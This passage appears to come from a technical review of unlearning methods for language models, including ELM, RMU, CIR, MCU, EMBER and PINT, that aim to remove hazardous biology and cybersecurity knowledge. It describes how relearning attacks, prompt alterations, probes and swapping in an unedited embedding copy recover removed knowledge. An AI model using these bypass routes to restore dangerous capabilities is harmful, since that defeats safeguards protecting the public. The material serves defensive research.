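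| Llama3-70B | Original | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama3-70B | ELM | 33.7 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 4.8 |

On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU removed about the same amount of knowledge, and RMU kept slightly more general knowledge. ELM's advantage was that its text had a reverse perplexity much closer to the original model's. The result on Llama3-70B is encouraging because most unlearning experiments use models no larger than about a tenth of that size.

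On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM's reverse perplexity was worse than RMU's (7.4 against 3.0). RMU had removed much less biology knowledge from this model, so it had probably disrupted the text less. The measure is also doubtful, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so scores well. RMU's score was better than the original model's, and on Llama3-8B, the version without instruction training, ELM lowered reverse perplexity from 9.1 to 4.5. Unlearning is unlikely to have improved the writing that much.

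The comparison with RMU on the Llama models also makes ELM look better than it is. Gandikota and colleagues kept RMU's target length at 6.5 for every model, although Li and colleagues had used a much longer one on larger models. On Llama-3-8B, ELM scored 33.3% on WMDP biology and 57.2% on MMLU. Huu-Tien and colleagues had already achieved a lower WMDP biology score and a higher MMLU score with Adaptive RMU at layer 7.

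### What each loss contributes

Gandikota and colleagues repeated the Zephyr-7B experiment with one loss removed at a time. In another run, they kept the erase loss but replaced its target with random values.

| Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
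| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Random erase target | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 10.9 |

Removing the retain loss makes the model lose all its abilities, including those MMLU tests. If the erase loss is removed instead, the model still trains on evasive, guided text but keeps its full score on WMDP biology, so learning to change the subject does not affect its multiple-choice answers.

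Without the fluency loss, ELM's reverse perplexity is 29.8, worse than RMU's 24.8, and its sample answer in the paper is a row of dots. So ELM's better text comes from the fluency loss, and the novice target alone breaks the model's writing about as badly as RMU's random vector does. The extreme target that η = 500 produces would explain this. Larger models seem to need the fluency loss less, since leaving it out made little difference to any score on Llama3-70B or the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5.

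The novice-to-expert ratio mattered more for removing biology knowledge than for removing cybersecurity knowledge. A random target removed nearly as much cybersecurity knowledge as the target based on the ratio, but it left most of the biology knowledge in place.

### Harry Potter

To test ELM on something other than weapons, Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B Chat. They compared it with RMU and with WhoIsHarryPotter, a 2023 method that trains a copy of the model further on the books, then trains the original to give less probability to the tokens that became more likely in the copy. Accuracy on four-choice questions about the series fell from 66.4% to 38.3% with ELM, 51.0% with RMU and 58.6% with WhoIsHarryPotter. ELM also reduced MMLU accuracy the least, from 47.0% to 45.3%. The model could still answer some of the Harry Potter questions after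 ELM, since 38.3% is well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Gandikota and colleagues warned that they might not have tuned RMU enough here, and a later test supports that concern. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) tried 200 settings for each method on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. RMU lowered accuracy on the Harry Potter questions almost as much as ELM did, from 74.2% to 34.2% compared with 32.7% for ELM, and did less damage to MMLU scores.

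### What an ELM model writes

A model trained with ELM can write fluent text that is still strange. When asked what a protein of the Epstein-Barr virus does in cancer, the ELM version of Zephyr-7B wrote "Ew", moved on to computer viruses and what "the novice writer" might know about them, and ended with the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*. When asked how to list the options in a hacking tool, it wrote as a blogger who was "a total rubbish coder". Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that some outputs lack meaning or relevance.

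These answers differ from those of a model that had never been trained on the topic, which would have no reason to call it hazardous or change the subject. The changes of subject, and probably the talk of novices, come from ELM's training text. ELM has taught the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the topic.

Ashuach and colleagues measured fluency more directly than reverse perplexity does. They gave each model 100 prompts on the erased subject and related harmless ones, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers from 0 to 2.

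| Model and erased subject | Original | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 1.24 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, biology | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 1.27 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2-2B, cybersecurity | 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Models edited with ELM produced better text than those edited with RMU after losing cybersecurity knowledge, but much worse text after losing biology knowledge. Given a harmless opening about viruses needing host cells, the ELM version of Llama continued with "blah blah blah" and offered to talk about "[insert random topic here]". The RMU version of Llama also failed to continue this prompt coherently. After a sentence about carcinogens, the ELM version of Gemma produced a long string of web-page formatting codes.

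Ashuach and colleagues were proposing a rival method, CRISP, and chose each method's settings by its accuracy on questions, without considering fluency. That may have hurt ELM, because its fluency depends on the weight given to one of its training losses. Even so, ELM's advantage in fluency doesn't hold for every model and subject.

### Harmless knowledge near the erased topic

As with RMU, the MMLU average doesn't reflect the damage close to the erased topic. Gandikota and colleagues found that ELM and RMU did similar damage on the nearest MMLU subjects, and they list this damage among ELM's limitations.

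For *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe questions in each field that resemble WMDP's in subject and technical depth. They then tested the models published by the inventors of ELM and RMU. The original Zephyr-7B answered 98% of the biology questions and 96% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. After ELM, it answered 28% and 35%, so in biology it was barely better than guessing. After RMU, it answered 47% and 46%. The ELM version of Llama-3-8B did somewhat better than the ELM version of Zephyr-7B, with 48% in biology and 38% in cybersecurity.

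Each field has only 100 questions, so each score could be off by about ten points, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. The questions are also probably easier than the expert level Diamant and colleagues intended, since the original models got nearly all of them right. But these problems can't explain a loss of 50 to 70 points. ELM removes far more than the dangerous knowledge, including ordinary virology that someone might want to use the model for.

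### Inside the model and under attack

Linear probes trained on Zephyr-7B's activations after either ELM or RMU answered the WMDP questions at close to chance at every layer. On forget text, both methods made the lengths of the activations abnormal in the early layers. The lengths returned to normal in the middle layers with ELM but stayed abnormal through the last layer with RMU. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that this is why RMU harms fluency more. The return to normal lengths also fits the way ELM trains, since the upper layers are frozen and can produce ordinary text only from the kinds of activations they could already process.

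The paper describes ELM as robust to attack. GCG, the automated attack that had failed against RMU, also failed against ELM even after more than 5,000 steps, though it succeeded on the original models within 200 steps. A faster attack called BEAST failed too.

Gandikota and colleagues' own retraining test is less favourable. After they fine-tuned the ELM model on the original forget set, accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, which is more than a third of the accuracy it had lost. Cybersecurity accuracy rose from 27.2% to 29.4%. Some of the biology gain may be new learning, because the forget set includes the papers the questions were based on. They conclude that retraining can bring the knowledge back, but with difficulty.

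The knowledge can also be recovered without training. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found that altering the prompts raised the ELM version of Zephyr-7B to 57.3% on WMDP biology but hardly changed RMU's score. Much of the knowledge must therefore have remained in ELM's weights, even though the linear probes had detected almost none of it.

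## 2025 and 2026: why removed knowledge returns, and how unlearning relates to concept erasure

Retraining an unlearned model on its whole forget set, as Gandikota and colleagues did with ELM, can't show whether the knowledge that returns was hidden in the model or learned again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that distinguishes the two, and later work has adopted it.

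### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly, for questions whose answers nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the answer been different. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer must be zero.

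Nobody can compute that for a real model, so the test approximates it. The tester collects facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearns all of them. The tester then retrains the model on four fifths of the facts and tests it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning only taught the model to suppress its answers, retraining undoes the suppression and the held-out answers return. The retraining facts can't teach the held-out ones, so any accuracy the model regains on them must come from information still in the weights. A failure to recover the facts doesn't prove that they were removed, because the retraining may have been too weak.

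Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, at settings that reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models' held-out accuracy after retraining was at least 88% of the original model's after the same retraining. Lucky guesses alone can't explain that figure. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions, random guessing would score 25%, which is only about 36% of the original's score.

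Facts learned by fine-tuning behaved differently. One dataset consisted of random birthdays taught to the model before unlearning. The first version of the dataset gave some names two birthdays, and retraining recovered the "unlearned" birthdays. Once this error was fixed, retraining recovered nothing, according to a correction in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024). Tests on invented people, such as the fictitious authors used for TULIP, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

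### The directions that retraining restores first

Xiao, Xu and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026). RMU cut accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining brought it back to 54.6%. On the biology questions, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 26.7% and recovered to 49.8%. RMU also lowered MMLU accuracy far more than in its original tests, from 65.1% to 52.8% in the cybersecurity run. The retain set came from the same field as the forget set, a setup RMU is known to handle badly.

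To explain the recovery, Xiao and colleagues computed the principal components of the model's activations on the forget set. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few of these directions accounted for most of the variance, and unlearning moved the activations mainly along them. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Unlearning moved the activations less along the low-variance directions, but more of that movement survived retraining.

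Their analysis gives a formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses along a direction with variance s after T steps:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−a·s·T)

where a is a constant. Suppose T is large enough to reverse 95% of the change along a high-variance direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses only 3%, and reaching 95% would take a hundred times as many steps.

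The formula makes the rough assumptions that activations are a linear function of the weights and that RMU's target is small random noise. In fact, the target is a fixed vector that can be longer than the activations. The measurements are better evidence because the same pattern appeared with several unlearning losses and with both low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning.

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) illustrate the effect of shared directions by training a small Llama model to forget that the capital of France is Paris. The update weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the Paris fact, because most of what the model computes for the two sentences is the same. Much of the apparent forgetting was damage to a general ability, such as answering questions about capitals. An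 attacker who retrains the model on the Spain fact repairs that ability, which also restores the Paris fact.

### Keeping the update out of shared directions

CIR, Sondej and Yang's remedy, filters the weight update. For each token, the update to a weight matrix is the product of the activation vector entering the matrix and the gradient vector at its output. CIR removes the components of each vector that many texts share, then multiplies what is left. It removes them by subtracting the part along the mean and the leading principal components, 24 for activations and 36 for gradients. It recomputes these directions after every pass through the forget set.

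They paired CIR with a loss called MLP Breaking, which penalises the dot product between the current and original outputs of each feed-forward block (MLP) until the two are perpendicular. RMU instead pulls the model towards a long random vector.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), from Xiao and colleagues, makes a similar removal when computing the loss. It removes the mean direction and the leading components before measuring how far an activation is from its target, so moving activations along them does little to reduce the loss. The table gives their results on WMDP cybersecurity, in percent. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, is an older technique that looks for weights at which small changes barely affect the loss.

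| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 65.3 |

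With CIR and MLP Breaking, MCU held accuracy after retraining to 31.6% and lowered MMLU by less than half a point. Most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU alone barely helped RMU, which is less than the theory would suggest. Replacing MCU with SAM gave even better results on cybersecurity but worse results on biology, where accuracy after retraining was 31.4% with SAM and 26.4% with MCU. The held-out fifth contains only about 40 cybersecurity questions and 30 biology questions, so gaps of this size don't establish whether SAM or MCU is better.

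Xiao and colleagues also tested the explanation by varying which 32 directions they removed from the loss. Accuracy after retraining was 31.6% when they removed the highest-variance directions, 36.9% with middle-ranked directions and 37.6% with random ones, so the choice of directions seems to matter.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) looked at the weight changes directly. On biology text, the highest-variance directions corresponded to words such as "virus" and "RNA", and even "the" and "in", while the low-variance ones corresponded to specialist phrases such as "plasmid-only reverse genetics". Within the components analysed, 34% of a simulated attacker's weight change was in the top 50 directions, compared with 33% to 41% for four earlier unlearning methods and about 6% for the RepSelect method, which dampens those directions in the update.

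RepSelect lowered the probability of correct answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best earlier method, as measured after retraining. Part of that margin arises because every method had to stop once it had slightly changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text, and by then the older methods had removed little knowledge of biology. This stopping rule is still reasonable, because Sondej and Yang found across 50 runs that forgetting survived retraining only if it happened before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%.

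All these experiments remove small sets of facts. The forget set for CIR has three short sentences for each of a few hundred questions, and Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe in biology or cybersecurity would take orders of magnitude more.

### Editing features and token embeddings

Other methods search for the knowledge before editing it. CRISP and PISCES use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. CRISP selects features that are active on the forget set but not on the retain set, and fine-tunes the model to suppress them. PISCES uses such features to edit the feed-forward weights directly, without fine-tuning. This method mainly stops a model from writing about a subject and has little effect on the model's multiple-choice scores.

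Both methods do not change the token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. These vectors also carry some knowledge. For example, the vectors for "Hogwarts" and "wand" share a component. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) introduced EMBER to remove such components. EMBER factorises the embedding matrix into directions that each belong to a small group of tokens, selects the directions whose tokens fit the subject, and subtracts them from those tokens' embeddings. It changes the embeddings of at most 174 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.14% of the vocabulary.

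Suslik and colleagues tested 18 subjects, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, but not WMDP. On Llama, accuracy after relearning was 70% for RMU and 76% for CRISP. Adding EMBER reduced these to 47% and 52%. The lowest accuracy, 35%, came from combining EMBER with a method that uses matrix factorisation to find directions in the feed-forward activations and then removes them from the weights. Although it edited few tokens, this combination also lowered accuracy on neighbouring subjects, such as other fantasy novels, from 92.4% to 76.4%, and on MMLU from 65.0% to 60.4%.

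The direction of the edit matters, as it did for MCU. EMBER alone reduced accuracy on the erased subjects from 84.4% to 45.8%, while adding random noise of the same kind to the same embeddings left it at 76.9%. The edit can be bypassed because it covers only English tokens. It can also be undone in some models, including Gemma-2, that use the same matrix to read and predict tokens. EMBER edits only the copy used for reading, so an attacker could replace it with the unedited copy.

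### How LEACE and RMU differ

LEACE and RMU are easiest to compare on a single label: whether a token comes from a text about the forbidden subject.

For this label, LEACE makes the two classes' mean activations equal, which is the condition for linear guardedness. RMU drives the means apart, because it moves the activations of forbidden text to c·u and keeps those of all other text unchanged. After successful RMU, a linear probe should therefore easily detect that a text is about virology.

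RMU is stricter than LEACE within the forbidden subject. With two classes, LEACE removes only a single direction. Sentences about two different viruses stay distinguishable if they differ in any other direction, so a model could lose the information about which subject a text covers and still retain every fact about that subject. If RMU worked perfectly, it would give every token in the forget set the same activation. No classifier, linear or nonlinear, could then tell one fact from another at that layer, which LEACE can't guarantee even for labelled facts.

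But RMU achieves this only for the current weights. The facts can remain in the layers RMU didn't train, and those layers can use them again once retraining moves the activations away from c·u.

### Independence without collapse

Forgetting does not require every token to have the same activation. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, November 2026) introduces PINT (Prefix-representation Independence of the Next Token), which requires only that the activation carry no information about the next token. Like Obliviator in concept erasure, PINT uses training to reduce a kernel-based measure of statistical dependence, in this case the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC).

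Take m positions in the forget text, with final-layer activations z₁ to zₘ. Let Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/2σ²), which is near 1 when two activations are close and near 0 when they are far apart on the scale σ. Let Lᵢⱼ be 1 if positions i and j have the same next token and 0 otherwise. Then

HSIC = (1/m²) · trace(KHLH)

where the matrix H subtracts the row and column averages. The result is large when positions with the same next token have unusually similar activations. Computed over the full distribution, it is zero exactly when activation and next token are independent.

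Suppose two of four positions precede "florist" and two precede "developer", and each position has one of two activations that are far apart. If each word has its own activation, HSIC is 0.25. If each activation occurs once with each word, HSIC is 0. It is also 0 if all four positions share one activation. RMU is designed to produce this last case, while either of the last two satisfies PINT's objective. Those two cases also satisfy LEACE's condition with the next token as the label, since independence makes the mean activation the same for every next token.

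Shkabrii and colleagues proved that a small RMU loss forces HSIC to be small. If p is the frequency of the most common next token, then

HSIC ≤ (p/σ²) · average of ‖zⱼ − c·u‖²

The proof relies on the kernel in K being an inner product between feature vectors φ(z). It groups the positions by next token and adds up each group's deviations from the mean feature vector. HSIC is the sum of the squared lengths of these totals, divided by m². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a group of n positions contributes at most n times its summed squared deviations, and n is at most pm. HSIC is therefore at most p times the average squared deviation from the mean. Measuring deviations from φ(c·u) instead can only increase that average, because the mean minimises it. The squared distance between two feature vectors is at most ‖z − z′‖²/σ², which gives the bound.

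The bound applies when RMU acts on the final layer. In practice, RMU acts on an early layer, and later layers can magnify small differences. The converse fails even at the final layer, as the example with two activations shows.

A second theorem uses HSIC to bound how much the model can recite. The share of next tokens it predicts correctly exceeds the share expected from guessing by at most C·√HSIC. The factor C depends on the model and could grow as HSIC falls, but in the paper's experiments it never grew enough to offset that fall.

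PINT's advantage over RMU is clearest when the knowledge to remove is closely related to the knowledge to keep. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a one-billion-weight Llama model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then used each method to remove the occupations of 256 of them. Both methods brought accuracy on those occupations close to chance. Accuracy on the same people's majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, but only to 97% with PINT. On the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, PINT reduced WMDP cybersecurity accuracy from 53.0% to 27.6% and MMLU accuracy by only 0.2 points.

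To look for hidden knowledge, they trained linear probes on ordinary text and applied them to the forgotten text. The probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens after PINT than after any other method. Probing is a weaker test than retraining, however. The knowledge about the invented people also came from fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that kind of knowledge easier to remove.

### Knowledge left in hidden states

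Linear probes had also found little of the removed knowledge in RMU models. In September 2026, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues tried a stronger method in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* At each layer, they trained a new output matrix on 80% of the forget-set questions to generate full answers from the activations, then tested it on the other 20%.

Their theory explains how a model's activations can contain information that its outputs don't show. If moving an activation in some direction raises all the logits equally, the output probabilities don't change, so the activation can store an answer along that direction without affecting the output. An unlearning method that scores only outputs doesn't penalize the model for keeping the answer there.

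The new probes recovered supposedly forgotten material from models whose outputs no longer showed it. On WMDP biology with Zephyr-7B, RMU had lowered multiple-choice accuracy further than two rival methods, which stayed above 40%, but the probes recovered substantially more from the RMU model than from the other two. RMU in practice therefore falls well short of the perfect collapse, in which no probe could recover the knowledge. The size of the leak is less certain, because an output matrix for this model has about 130 million weights, enough to learn a good deal from the training questions, and the comparison was with the original model rather than one that had never learned the facts.

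As a remedy, Reisizadeh and colleagues propose Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), which trains such probes during unlearning. The probes learn to extract the forgotten text at several layers, while the model learns to make them fail without losing its other abilities. The researchers tested this on BBC news articles with Llama-2-7B, scoring how closely the model's continuations matched the originals. After a short retraining, the score was 26.8 with PARS and 41.3 with SAM, compared with 56.3 before any unlearning.

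The facts in the articles were harder to remove than the wording. After retraining, PARS scored 45.3 and SAM 50.1 on questions about these facts. The original model had scored 63.7. On a set of fictitious authors, PARS did no better after retraining than NPO, an older method that only lowers the probability of the forget text.
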